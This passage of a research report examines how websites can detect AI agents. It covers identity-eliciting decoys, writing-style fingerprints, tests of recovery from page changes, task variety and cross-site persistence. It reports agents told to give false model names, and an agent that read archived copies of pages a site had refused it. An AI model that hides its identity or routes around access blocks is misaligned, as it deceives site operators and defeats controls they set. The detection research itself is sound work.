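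The agents sent 27 replies to the address in the message, some empty and others with a false or placeholder name. These replies were useless for identifying the model, but they may still show that something had read and understood the message, which is what an analyst looking for agents wants to know. If an actor does not respond, the analyst learns very little, because neither a well-defended agent nor a script would reply.

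### Making writing a condition of access

*Say Shibboleth* replaces hidden instructions with a requirement that looks like part of the job. One of its decoys offers passwords and keys for electrical substations. To connect, a visitor must state which model it uses, and to get the keys it must write an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. This decoy obtained the model's true name in 14 of 15 runs, in the same comparison where the hidden message failed all 30 times.

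Agents often gave a false name first, frequently that of a retired model. Across three decoys, 32% of runs included at least one false name. The researchers therefore listed the names agents commonly borrow and took the first valid name not on the list. This identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% when they took whichever name came first.

When there was no valid name, they used the writing. They broke each text into overlapping strings of two to five characters and gave more weight to strings that appeared in few texts. Averaging the results for all the texts in a run gave a list of numbers, f. They made a similar average, T_m, for each known model m, and subtracted the overall average μ from both. The predicted model was the one for which

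cos(f − μ, T_m − μ)

was largest. The cosine is 1 when two lists have the same proportions, and falls as they diverge. Adding a new model requires only a few samples of its writing.

The researchers tested 15 models and instructed six of them to hide their identity and give a false name. The results below are for a decoy that imitates an office approving equipment changes.

| Evidence used | 15 models | Six models, no instruction to lie | Six models told to lie |
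|---|---|---|---|
| Stated name | 90% | 95% | 8% |
| Writing | 54% | 81% | 77% |
| Name if valid, otherwise writing | 92% | 100% | 8% |

The substation decoy gave similar results for 15 models. Accuracy was 88% using names, 45% using writing and 91% using both, compared with about 7% for guessing. The combined accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tested on a harness or a kind of task that was not in the training data.

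Telling the agents to lie made their stated names almost useless but barely affected the evidence from their writing. Pasquini and colleagues suggest believing a name only if their collection already includes samples of that model's writing, which raised the combined accuracy for lying agents from 8% to 79%. This worked because none of the three false names in the experiment belonged to a model in the collection. An attacker who claimed to be a model in the collection would defeat the rule.

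These percentages show how well the method tells models apart. The experiment included no scripts or human attackers, so it did not measure how often either would pass the test. A person could write the log entry, and a script could get it from a model. Some agents also behaved a little like scripts. One wrote a set of texts for the first substation, then submitted two of them again for the next, changing only the site's name.

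The way a visitor responds to a rejected request may be better evidence that it is an agent than the prose it writes. One agent tried to connect without stating a model. The server rejected the request with a list of the missing details, and two seconds later the agent sent a complete one. Another agent submitted a text that was too short, received an error and sent a longer version about five seconds later. A script could do this only if its programmer had foreseen the requirement or had connected a model to handle errors.

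Such decoys may become less effective as attackers learn about them. Pasquini and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacking agent recognized 19% of common honeypots without help and 97% after receiving a list of clues.

### Asking agents to identify themselves

An observer can also ask directly. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three browsing agents, from Anthropic, Google and Perplexity, to complete a survey they had earlier given to people. They ran each agent 90 times, with three versions of the survey and different instructions. One version asked participants not to use AI, and another blocked copying and pasting.

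| Agent | Completed surveys | Reported using AI | Gave its own name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 35 | 34 | 33 |
| Perplexity | 28 | 27 | 26 |
| Gemini | 0 | – | – |

Gemini refused the survey every time because the consent form asked for authentic human responses. Claude refused all 30 times when the survey asked participants not to use AI. Perplexity completed that version seven times, but each time it chose the answer saying it could not guarantee that it would avoid using AI. Telling the agents to finish "naturally without being detected" made them less likely to complete the survey.

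In 61 of 63 completed surveys, the agent admitted that an AI had filled in the survey, but the agents had not been told to lie on this question. In *Say Shibboleth*, where agents were told to give a false name, they did so in 92% of runs. Asking about AI use is therefore an easy way to find agents whose users aren't trying to conceal them, but a denial is weak evidence that the visitor is human.

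An admission can also be wrong. In the earlier Mechanical Turk surveys, 39% of participants said they had used AI, but some may have clicked at random, and others had probably filled in the form themselves with a chatbot's help.

### Other software that can read

Customer-service chatbots would pass many of these tests. A company's chatbot may well end its next reply with the word "marble" if an analyst asks it to, and it can answer a question about a long report. But it may be unable to do anything except answer customers, in which case it would be a false positive in a search for general-purpose agents.

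Scripts that use a language model to fill in one field are harder to recognize because they also act on websites. A program that applies for hundreds of jobs might take the name and address from a table, upload the same file each time, and ask a language model to answer "Why do you want to work here?" The answers may be fluent, specific to each employer and different every time. An AI-writing detector would flag them, and a rule requiring an original paragraph would let the program through.

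The employer could learn more by placing a request away from the field the model fills. For example, a sentence above the upload button could ask applicants to start the file name with the job reference number. The program would probably upload "cv.pdf" as usual, because it never sends that part of the page to its model. An agent that reads the whole page could rename the file first. Some agents would miss the sentence or lack a tool for renaming files, so a wrongly named file would not rule out an agent. A careful human applicant would also follow the request, so the employer would still need signs of automation from the same part of the visit.

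## Testing how the actor recovers from errors and changed pages

The request about the file name changes what an applicant must do to succeed. A website can also change the page itself, for instance by moving a form, and record what the visitor does next. An actor with a goal should look for another way to reach it when the usual way fails.

### Four responses to a failure

Suppose an account orders paper from an office-supply shop every Monday, and one Monday the "Order" button has moved into a menu labelled "Options". The account could respond in four ways.

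| Response | What the shop's log shows |
|---|---|
| Stop | No more requests, or a move to the next item on the shopping list |
| Retry | The same request as before, sent again |
| Fallback | A second method that the programmer prepared, such as the shop's quick-order form |
| New route | Searches or menus that the account has never used, followed by an order for the same paper |

A programmer can write the first three in advance, so only a new route is evidence of adaptive goal pursuit. Even an agent's retries may come from its harness rather than its model. A retry that always comes after exactly 30 seconds probably reflects a setting. Pasquini and colleagues correctly identified which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs, partly from how the harnesses handled delays.

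A scripted fallback can look like a newly devised solution to someone who sees it only once. *Performance, Scalability and Maintenance* (Schulz, Buchaim and colleagues, 2026) describes an RPA program with four ways of saving a medical report from a laboratory's website. It first tries to download the file. If that fails, it looks up the file's address, then tries to extract a copy from the browser's memory, and finally prints the page as a PDF. The program always tries them in the same order, so an observer who causes the same failure several times will see the pattern.

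Agents use fallbacks too. In the same study, an agent had instructions to search for a patient by full name and, if that failed, by first name. A crawler that opens every link may also find a moved button by accident, so the observer should check how many irrelevant pages the visitor opened before finding it.

### Running the test

The test has five steps.

1. The observer works out what the account normally achieves on the site, such as a completed order, and counts that as success.
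2. They prepare several small changes that still leave a way to succeed, and ask a few people to complete the task on each changed page.
3. For each visit, a random number decides whether the visitor gets a changed page or the usual one. Visits to the usual page are the control group.
4. A program classifies the visitor's next actions as a stop, retry, fallback or new route, using rules and a time limit that the observer set beforehand.
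5. The observer compares the success rate on changed pages with the rate in the control group.

Shoppers often leave without buying, so an observer with no control group would blame the change for ending some visits that would have ended anyway. Random assignment also lets the observer test whether the actor responds when its actions have different effects, as the causal definition of agency requires.

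*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova et al., 2026) provides six imitation websites suited to this kind of comparison. One setting replaces a single control with another version, such as a pop-up calendar with a box for typing the date. The task stays the same, and the site records the same event when the visitor chooses a date, so the rule for success still works.

Some changes are more informative than others. The table shows what one would expect from the way each kind of software works.

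| Change | Brittle script | Self-healing script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed button | Fails if it looks for the old name | Usually finds the button | Usually finds the button |
| Form moved to another page | Fails | Usually fails | Can search for the form |
| New required question | Submits the form without an answer | Submits the form without an answer | Can answer if it has the information |
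| Unavailable item | Stops, or orders a substitute from a list | Stops, or orders a substitute from a list | Can look for an equivalent |

A fixed workflow might also answer the new question if it sends every question on the form to a language model, but it would be less likely to find a form on another page.

The changes should not harm customers. Pretending an item is unavailable will mislead people and lose sales, so a shop should wait until something really runs out. It should also avoid confusing changes near the payment step. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on pages and apps with 42 kinds of interference, such as pop-ups, slow loading and misleading labels. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions and outcomes in 98.6% of runs on clean pages, but only 78.6% of runs with interference.

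### Redesigns and outages

Routine changes to a website can also serve as tests. *AI Agent Systems* (2026) lists A/B tests, translated pages, pop-ups and slow connections among the ordinary variations that can break automation. In an A/B test, a site shows different versions of a page to different visitors, usually at random, to see which works better. The test already has a control group, so the observer only needs to find out which version each account received.

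A full redesign usually reaches everyone at once. The observer can compare an account's visits before and after the change, and check whether accounts that clearly belong to people had similar trouble. If the site releases the redesign one region at a time, regions still on the old version can serve as a control group.

A partial outage reveals more about a visitor's goals than a complete one, which forces every visitor to either stop or retry. If a shop's search box stops working but its category pages still load, a visitor can reach the product by browsing. Failing to do so is only weak evidence that the visitor isn't an agent, because agents did much worse in *WAREX* (2025) when researchers inserted delays, outages and server errors between them and test websites.

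### How often scripts break

Most of the evidence on broken scripts comes from software testing, because many test scripts are public. Brisset, Rouvoy and colleagues (2021) explain in *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* that tests, crawlers and RPA all use locators, which are rules for finding an element on a page, such as "the button whose internal name is order-now". Locators can fail even when the page looks the same to a person.

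*Why do Record/Replay Tests of Web Applications Break?* (Hammoudi, Rothermel and Tonella, 2016) found 1,065 breakages in tests of 453 versions of popular web applications. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) reports that locators caused 73.6% of those breakages. The researchers behind *ReproBreak* searched 359 open-source projects for more recent cases and found 9,572 locator changes in 211 of them. Because developers sometimes change a locator that still works, the researchers put the old locators back into 580 updated tests and ran them, and 449 (77%) failed.

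Repairs often don't last. *Who's to Blame* reports that 81.7% of repaired tests broke again within six months.

Surveys of RPA users found similar results. In Robocorp's *The State of RPA 2022* (2022), 69% of respondents reported broken bots at least once a week. Pega found that 87% had some failures, though 44% called the amount small. Both companies sell automation software. The surveys also don't show how likely a particular bot is to keep working after a particular change, because a firm with hundreds of bots may see one break every week even if each is fairly reliable.

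*Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* (2025) reports that 26% of locators break between versions of a site when they use XPath, a notation that often describes an element by its position in the page's code. If a script needs eight such locators and they break independently, it has roughly a 9% chance of surviving a new version (0.74⁸). In practice, one redesign often breaks many locators together, so the true chance is probably higher.

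### What self-healing tools can repair

Self-healing tools look for a missing element instead of stopping. A typical tool has stored several facts about the old "Order" button, such as its text, size, position and neighbors. When the locator fails, the tool compares these facts with every element on the new page and clicks the closest match. It can do this within a second, without a language model or any information about what an order is.

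This works well for small changes. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* reports that one such method, VON Similo, matched about 94% of elements between versions. A script that needs eight elements would then have a 61% chance of finding them all, again assuming the matches are independent. An observer who tests only with renamed buttons could easily mistake this script for an agent.

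The method is less reliable when an element's text or type changes substantially, and it can't supply information that the old script never needed. If the form now asks for a delivery zone, finding the "Order" button won't tell the script which zone to enter. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) makes a related point about unexpected pop-ups that block a page while a script is running. The button is still where the script expects it, so repairing the stored locator doesn't help. A programmer could add a rule that closes pop-ups, but that rule would be a fallback.

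### How well agents cope

Agents also fail often when pages change. *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 149 tasks on ten websites, first on normal pages and then with six kinds of change. It measured the share of checkpoints, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, that each model passed.

| Condition | Average share of checkpoints passed |
|---|---|
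| Normal page | 54% |
| Decoys and clutter in the page's code | 50% |
| Elements moved, rotated or resized | 46% |
| Actions fail at random, with probability 0.35 | 46% |
| Pop-ups | 43% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31% |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page doesn't say so | 26% |

Computer science students passed every checkpoint in all seven conditions. They averaged 7.7 steps with the unexplained double click and 7.0 on the normal page. Some agents kept repeating a click that did nothing, while others stopped early. In a website's log, these agents would look like scripts that retry or stop.

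The models in that experiment included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better. Wu and colleagues tested five web agents, four using GPT-5.5 and one using Claude Opus 4.8, and interference still reduced the number of tasks completed by 14% to 43%. The best agent went from 85.6% on clean pages to 71.4%. These figures count a task as complete if any of three attempts succeeded, so an observer who sees only one attempt should expect lower rates.

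In the same experiment, the researchers measured how much an agent's route changed. They counted the steps they would have to add, remove or replace to turn its route on the clean page into its route on the changed page, then divided by the length of the clean route. When both runs succeeded, the average was 0.81, or about eight edits for a ten-step route. Some of this difference may be ordinary variation, because agents can take different routes even when the page stays the same. An observer would need to measure that variation in the control group.

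A different route is also weak evidence unless the visitor succeeds. The web agent with the highest success rate under interference had the largest average difference, 1.34. A phone agent had the smallest difference, 0.79, and the lowest success rate. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents that give up early can leave short routes that resemble the original.

The harness affects how visible a change is to the agent. For *TimeWarp*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) rebuilt three websites in six designs each, from early web pages to modern ones. Across the designs, the success rate of the small model Qwen-3 VL 8B ranged from 20% to 28% when it read the pages' code and from 3% to 21% when it used screenshots with labelled elements. Changing only a page's appearance may therefore have no effect on an agent that reads the code.

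### The same job done by RPA and by an agent

Schulz and colleagues compared RPA and an agent on a real task. Both programs had to log in to the laboratory's website, find 69 patients and download their breast-scan reports. Each did the whole job twice, a week apart. The RPA program used Playwright, and the agent used Browser Use with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

| | RPA | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports downloaded | 142 of 142 | 137 of 142 |
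| Wrong or duplicate reports downloaded | 5 | 11 |
| Time per patient | 16 seconds | 207 seconds |
| Cost per report | $0.03 | $0.19 |

The agent missed five reports in the first round and none in the second, although the task was the same. An observer could have told the agent from the script by their speed and consistency, but not by their ability to adapt, because the website's layout never changed during the experiment. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't test whether the agent would have coped better with a redesign. Their study shows that an ordinary script can be more reliable than an agent on a stable site.

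*Autonomous Intelligent Agents for Natural-Language-Driven Web Execution with Integrated Security Assurance* (2026) comes closer to measuring recovery. It reports that an agent's loop of observing, reasoning and acting recovered from 67% of errors that would have stopped a fixed script. But an observer most needs a comparison between agents and self-healing tools, which this figure doesn't provide.

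### Scoring ten changes

Suppose an account meets ten different changes and still reaches its goal in eight cases. For illustration, assume that agents survive 80% of such changes, brittle scripts 10% and self-healing automation 60%. These rates are invented, although the two for scripts are close to the rough estimates above. If the results are independent, the likelihood ratio for an agent against a brittle script is

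(0.8 / 0.1)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.9)² ≈ 830,000

and the ratio for an agent against self-healing automation is

(0.8 / 0.6)⁸ × (0.2 / 0.4)² ≈ 2.5

The test almost rules out a brittle script but does little to distinguish an agent from self-healing automation. The ratio of 830,000 against brittle scripts is also sensitive to misclassification. If one in every thousand supposedly brittle scripts actually has a self-healing tool, the ratio against the whole group falls to about 2,500.

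The result also depends on how often agents recover from the changes. If they recover from only 50% of them, the ratio against self-healing automation becomes 0.36, so eight successes would be evidence against the actor being an agent. An observer therefore needs to run known agents and known self-healing tools through the same changes before interpreting a score.

Adding more renamed buttons won't help much, because a tool that can handle one can probably handle the others, so the results aren't independent. New required questions should work better. If agents answer 70% of them correctly and self-healing automation gets through 5%, three successes out of three give a likelihood ratio of 14³, or about 2,700, in favor of an agent. The three questions should require different information, so that a programmer can't prepare for all of them with one rule.

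### Agents that write scripts

An agent can write a script for a repeated task and run it instead of working out every step each time, which makes sense given the differences in time and cost that Schulz and colleagues measured. They also describe earlier work in which a language model wrote code to extract data from web pages, and the code then ran without the model. *ProAgent* (2023) had already proposed that agents build RPA-style workflows as well as carry them out.

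This kind of agent looks like a script until something breaks. For example, an account might copy a shop's prices at 2:00 every night with the same 40 requests. One night the shop moves its price list, and the first request fails. At 2:03 the account opens the home page, tries two menus and finds the list. At 2:10 it sends a new series of 40 requests, which it repeats every night afterwards. The evidence of an agent is in the seven minutes between 2:03 and 2:10, so an observer who samples one visit a week would probably miss it.

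Chen and colleagues tested agents that reuse what they have learned in this way. One method, ASI, saves short programs from earlier tasks. About 10% of its calls to these programs failed on the original websites, and 55% failed when pop-ups blocked the page. ASI's overall success rate fell from 54% on the original sites to 42% on changed versions and 16% on changed versions with pop-ups. But it called a saved program only about once in every six tasks, so most of this drop probably came from its ordinary steps.

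If an account fails the test, the observer should keep watching it for a while, because an agent may not notice that its script has failed until it next checks the results, perhaps a day later. A person might also have noticed the failure by then.

### People who repair bots

A bot may recover only because someone has repaired it, as when a programmer updates a script to handle coupons. The time between the failure and the first successful visit may show whether a person made the repair or the actor recovered on its own.

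People often need hours to fix a broken bot. In Robocorp's survey, 41% of respondents said it took more than five hours, and IDM's *Broken Bots challenge RPA users* adds that some needed 24 hours or more. But simple repairs can be much quicker. *Web Element Relocalization in Evolving Web Applications* cites an average of 0.60 hours to repair a set of tests after a new release when the locators use elements' internal names, and 3.05 hours when they use XPath. Fixing a single locator should take even less time.

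| Time until the account succeeds again | Likely explanations |
|---|---|
| Under a second | A fallback or a self-healing tool |
| Several seconds to a few minutes | An agent; a person already at the keyboard |
| Half an hour to a day | A human maintainer; an agent that checks its script on a timer or waits for approval |

These ranges are rough, but the observer can narrow them by making changes at random times, including nights and weekends. If an account recovers within ten minutes at any hour, its repairs probably don't depend on one person's working day. If it recovers only on weekday mornings, someone is probably fixing it. When many accounts fail together and recover in the same minute, they may be running copies of one script that a software company has updated.

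Repair time is becoming less informative because a developer can get a new script from an AI coding assistant and run it within minutes. An automatic alert could also start the assistant without the developer. The bot and assistant together would then adapt without human help, though perhaps only to keep one narrow task running.

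## Measuring variety of tasks and following goals across sites

A bot that an AI assistant keeps repairing may still work after every site redesign but only copy prices. A general-purpose agent can also book flights, fill in forms and answer email, and when one site fails, it can look for what it needs on another. An analyst usually needs records from more than one site to observe either this range of tasks or the move between sites.

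### What each observer can see

A shop can record everything an actor does on its own pages but nothing it does elsewhere, so it may see only a small part of what an agent does. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) analyzed requests to the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser between July and October 2025. Only 3.5% of the requests involved Amazon. A company with many services can record more of an agent's activity. Gmail, YouTube, Google Maps, and Google Docs with its sister programs together accounted for at least a quarter of the requests.

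A content-delivery network stores copies of websites' pages close to their visitors and passes other requests on to the sites. Because it serves many sites, it can notice when the same visitor appears on several. Staufer and colleagues mention that Cloudflare, which runs such a network, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic signatures to get around blocks. A single site might log only a blocked crawler and, later, an unfamiliar visitor.

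Login providers and payment companies also see activity across sites, but only when an account signs in or makes a payment. The login provider learns which site the account signed in to and when, and the payment company learns the seller, amount and time. Most requests to Comet's agent would not appear in either company's records, since only 2.3% involved registering or logging in, 0.3% involved booking a flight and 0.1% involved booking a place to stay.

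| Observer | What it can record | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| One website | Every action on its own pages | Everything elsewhere |
| Content-delivery network | Requests to all the sites it serves | Sites on other networks |
| Login provider | Which sites an account signs in to, and when | What the account does there |
| Payment company | Seller, amount and time | Searches, and tasks that cost nothing |

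The company that supplies an agent's model may not have a complete record either. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) explains that the company can follow whole sessions in its own coding agent, Claude Code, but cannot reliably tell which of the requests customers send to its models belong to the same agent session.

### Linking sessions into one actor

An observer has to decide which sessions belong together before measuring variety or persistence. A shared login or payment card is fairly strong evidence. A cookie, a small file that a site stores in a browser to recognize it later, works well on one site, but an agent that starts with a fresh browser each time won't have it. Network addresses and browser fingerprints are weaker evidence. Fayolle and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent always reports the same screen size and number of processor cores, so an observer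 who links sessions by these attributes could mistake thousands of customers for one actor.

Mistakenly merging several actors into one makes the merged actor look more varied than any of them is, and can also make it look persistent. Suppose one customer of a cloud agent fails to find a lamp in a shop, and the observer has merged this customer with 200 others. If each of the others has a 1% chance of looking for lamps in a second shop within the hour, there is an 87% chance that at least one will. If one does, the observer will see what looks like a single actor pursuing the same goal in both shops.

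Wrongly splitting one agent's activity among several actors has the opposite effect. If an agent uses a separate account for each kind of task, and the observer treats the accounts as separate actors, each one will look as narrow as a script. Splitting also hides persistence, because the failure and the second attempt end up in different records. If an agent takes its goal to a second site after half of its failures, but the observer links only 60% of those second attempts to the first, the agent will seem to persist after only 30% of its failures.

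One person can run several agents at once, so an observer who counts three simultaneous sessions as three people may be wrong. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and office work, ran three or more agents at the same time at some point each week. Among OpenAI's own staff, nearly 29% of users ran five or more at once during the week studied.

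Even when a site links activity to the correct account, it may not be able to separate the agent's actions from the user's. Comet works inside its user's browser, so a shop's record for one account can contain both the user's purchases and the agent's. Unless the agent identifies itself, the shop will measure the variety of their combined activity.

An analyst can test how much the linking affects the results by calculating each marker twice, first with only the strong links and then with the weaker ones added. If an actor looks like an agent only after the weaker links are added, the linking may have created the pattern.

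### Counting kinds of task

The simplest measure of variety is the number of different kinds of task an actor performs. But this gives a task the actor did once as much weight as one it did a thousand times. Shannon entropy, a measure of how hard it is to guess which kind of task comes next, avoids the problem. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of each kind of task, the entropy is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

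and the effective number of task types is e^H. An actor with an effective number of 4 is as varied as one that divides its tasks equally among four kinds.

For a script that checks prices 98% of the time and logs in 2% of the time, the two terms are 0.020 and 0.078. They sum to 0.098, and e^0.098 is 1.10. The table compares this script with two other invented actors.

| Actor | Shares of its tasks | Kinds of task | Effective number |
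|---|---|---|---|
| Price-checking script | 98%, 2% | 2 | 1.10 |
| Agent | 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 10% | 5 | 4.30 |
| Twelve scripts on one account | 12 equal shares | 12 | 12 |

The twelve scripts score almost three times as high as the agent, although each can do only one thing. One might download invoices, another check stock and a third send reminders. If a company ran them all through one account, that account would look more versatile than most agents, so a high score is weak evidence of a general-purpose agent until the observer has ruled out a collection of scripts.

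Short records make actors look less varied. The effective number can't exceed the number of tasks observed, so an actor seen doing three things can't score above 3. Even with 20 tasks recorded, the agent in the table would score about 3.9 on average, because its rarer tasks are sometimes missing or underrepresented by chance. Analysts should therefore compare actors with records of similar length. They should also count tasks rather than page requests, since a single price check might involve a thousand pages and a flight booking only twenty.

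### Choosing the categories

The effective number also depends on how finely the analyst divides tasks. To build their categories, Yang and colleagues grouped a sample of requests by similarity of meaning, had the groups summarized, and then merged, split and expanded them by hand. When too many requests fell under "other", they looked for missing categories. This gave them six broad topics, such as productivity and shopping, which they divided into subtopics and then into 90 tasks. If "other" counts as a category, the effective number for their data is about 5.5 by topic but about 20 by subtopic. A threshold such as "more than five kinds of task" is therefore meaningful only with the list of categories it was based on.

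Very fine task categories can make a simple script look varied. If "check the price of a kettle" and "check the price of a toaster" count as different tasks, a scraper with a long product list will seem more varied than any agent. Very broad categories, such as "shopping", can hide the difference between a price check and a complicated return. One way to set the categories is to separate two tasks only if they need different procedures, so that a script for one could not do the other just by changing a name or number. The analyst should settle the list of categories before looking at any suspected agents, then check it on known scripts and known agents.

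Although Yang and colleagues knew what users had asked for, their automatic classifier agreed with reference labels on 89% of topics, 83% of subtopics and 81% of tasks. An outside observer usually sees only the pages an actor visited, which may not reveal the goal. In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) asked 248 people in the US and UK to describe the tasks behind parts of their own browsing histories. A language model judged that 71.8% of the descriptions did not match the pages. Some people had described an intention, such as finding a good laptop, when the record showed just one product page. Others had pursued several unrelated goals in one stretch of browsing.

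### What people use agents for

Published data on agents' work covers several products, but the studies count different things. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) cites an analysis that counted tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models. Anthropic counted tool calls, which are individual actions such as running code or sending an email.

| Source | What it counts | Largest uses |
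|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Requests to Comet's agent | Productivity 36%, learning 21%, media 16%, shopping 10% |
| Anthropic | Tool calls by customers' agents | Software engineering, nearly 50% |
| OpenRouter analysis | Tokens | Programming, 58% |
| Johnston and colleagues | Each Codex user's mix of requests, averaged | Mostly software work |

Counting tool calls or tokens gives more weight to long tasks. Writing a program may take hundreds of actions, while making a restaurant reservation takes a few, so software's share of tasks is probably lower than its share of tool calls. Codex and Comet also attract different users, since Codex began as a tool for programmers and Comet is a web browser. An observer of public websites would probably see a mix of tasks closer to Comet's, because much of a coding agent's work takes place on its user's computer.

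These totals don't show how varied one user's agent is. If 100 people each give their agent one kind of task, their combined record can be as varied as that of one person who uses an agent for everything. An average over users has the same problem, because it describes a typical mix that perhaps no individual has. Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring individual variety by comparing each request with the same user's next one, and in most cases the topic stayed the same. Users switched topics least often after requests about productivity, learning and careers, and most often after requests about travel.

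People also seem to use agents for a wider range of tasks as they gain experience. Comet users' first requests were more often about travel and media, while their later ones shifted toward productivity, learning and careers. At OpenAI, where nearly everyone uses Codex, staff also gave it research, planning, recruiting and sales work. But heavy users may also automate the same job repeatedly. Johnston and colleagues found that 26.6% of Codex users had used "skills", which are reusable, shareable instructions for complex workflows, and an agent that runs the same skill every Monday will look a lot like RPA.

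One user's agent will probably show a narrow range of tasks over an afternoon and a wider range over several months, though some agents will stay narrow indefinitely. Low variety is weak evidence that a visitor is not an agent, because it may only reflect what the user asks for.

### New combinations of tasks

How an actor combines tasks may reveal more than how many kinds of task it does. Suppose two accounts each read email, search for hotels and send messages, in equal shares, so both have an effective number of 3. In the first account, three scripts do these jobs at fixed times, and none uses another's results. In the second, the actor uses the result of one task in the next. It finds the date and venue of a conference in an email, searches for a hotel nearby on those dates, and sends the booking details to a colleague.

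Jang and colleagues used this idea when they had a language model, GPT-5.4, assemble test tasks for agents. They required at least 30% of the steps in each task to depend on the result of an earlier step. An observer could calculate a similar share from an actor's record, for instance by checking whether the dates in a hotel search had appeared in an email just before. This works only for an observer that can read both the email and the search, such as a company that provides both services.

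A script can pass information between tasks too, so the analyst should also check whether the combination of tasks is new. A script that connects a booking form to an invoice produces the same sequence every time someone fills in the form. A sequence that is rare among other accounts and new to the account itself is more likely to come from a person or agent that put it together for the occasion. It also helps to measure how often new combinations appear, because twelve scripts will usually have shown everything they do within a week or a month, while an agent whose user gives it varied tasks will keep producing new combinations.

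Perplexity's data suggests that agents attract requests that span more than one occupation or bundle several dependent tasks. *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026) found both kinds more often among requests to the company's Computer agent than among requests to its search product. The researchers had an interest in the outcome, as PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out. The finding is still plausible, since people have little reason to give a search engine a job it can't carry out.

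Weaker agents may fail at such combinations. *MyPCBench* (2026) tested six models on tasks that use a person's files and applications. On average, the models earned 61% of the available points for simple, well-defined actions and 48% for tasks that required reconciling information from several sources. The smallest model, with 9 billion parameters, earned 14% and 1%, respectively. An observer looking for combinations would probably miss an agent running on such a model.

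### Following a goal to another site

Persistence across sites means pursuing the same goal on another site after the first one fails or blocks the actor, and carrying over information from the first attempt. If a traveler can't get a room at one hotel and then searches a booking site for the same town, dates and price limit, the matching details suggest the two searches serve one goal. Visiting a second site doesn't show persistence by itself, because actors visit many sites for unrelated reasons.

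*Odysseys* uses 200 tasks to measure how well agents work across sites. Jang and colleagues started with 2,380 pieces of browsing history and kept 696 after checking them. They had GPT-5.4 combine these into 90 longer tasks, and wrote 30 more based on their own online searches. GPT-5.4 also expanded the original pieces into 80 harder tasks, which people then reviewed. The tasks therefore resemble what people do online, but most are not records of any one person's session.

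In one easy task, the agent has to find a recipe for Brussels sprouts with Parmesan and balsamic vinegar, check whether a cookware maker sells a certain pot in light green, and start a video about installing a dishwasher. Each of the three sites would record a short, ordinary visit. In a harder task, the agent has to plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a real game at each, transport between them, places to stay, and local food.

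The researchers gave each model up to 100 steps and counted a task as successful only if the agent met every requirement.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 45 | 97.8% | 80.0% | 31.1% |
| Medium | 46 | 71.7% | 58.7% | 17.4% |
| Hard | 109 | 11.0% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| All | 200 | 44.5% | 33.5% | 13.5% |

Opus 4.6 succeeded on 76.5% of the tasks when allowed up to 200 steps. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), published in October, still describes the best agents as completing fewer than half of them, which is true only with a 100-step limit. These models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

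The extra steps also mean an observer has to watch for longer. Opus 4.6 took about 30 minutes for 100 steps, so a 200-step task would take roughly an hour. An observer who closes the record after ten minutes without activity on one site could easily lose track of an agent that is busy on another.

Some of the agents' behavior in *Odysseys* fits the definition of persistence well. When a site refused access, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out the address of an old copy of the page in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, and read it there. It recovered a class schedule this way. The site's records would have shown a visitor who gave up. Only an observer who could see activity on both the site and the archive could have recognized that the agent was still pursuing its goal.

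In another task, Opus 4.6 opened seven or eight pages about clinical trials in a browser, then switched to a short program that requested the data through the site's API. A browser and a short program usually have different network fingerprints, so an observer who links sessions by fingerprint might count this agent as two actors. Even after switching methods, the agent never filled in the document its user had asked for.

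Agents also give up too early. On four of the seven tasks that GPT-5.4 failed completely, it wrote a detailed plan and then stopped after a few steps, sometimes without using the browser. As with failure on a changed page, failing a task is therefore only weak evidence that a visitor is not an agent.

### Removing an option

An observer with access to two sites can test for persistence directly. Suppose one company owns two online shops that both sell printer ink. A visitor searches the first shop for ink by the name of their printer, and the product page lists K-12 as the cartridge that printer takes.

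1. Before the test, the company defines success as a search for K-12 in the second shop within an hour.
2. For each visit, a random number decides whether the first shop offers the cartridge for sale or only describes it.
3. The company links visits to the two shops through an account that works in both.
4. It compares how often each actor looks for the cartridge in the second shop when the first one sells it and when it doesn't.

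The name K-12 is useful because the visitor had searched by printer name and probably learned the cartridge's name from the first shop. A visitor who then searches for K-12 in the second shop has carried the name over. The company would not be misleading anyone, since a shop may choose not to sell a product.

The figures below are invented, but they illustrate why the test needs both conditions.

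| Actor | Visits second shop if the first sells K-12 | Visits second shop if it doesn't | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper that copies the first shop's prices | 0% | 0% | 0 points |
| Price-comparison service | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Purchasing script with a backup supplier | 0% | 100% | 100 points |
| Agent | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Person | 10% | 40% | 30 points |

A price-comparison service always visits both shops, so an observer who looked only at what happens after the cartridge is removed from one shop would mistake it for a very persistent agent. The purchasing script is harder to rule out because its programmer told it to try the second shop whenever the first has no ink. The company could remove the cartridge from both shops. The script would then stop, while an agent might find a third shop that the account has never used. The company would need help from another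 observer, such as a payment company, to see that.

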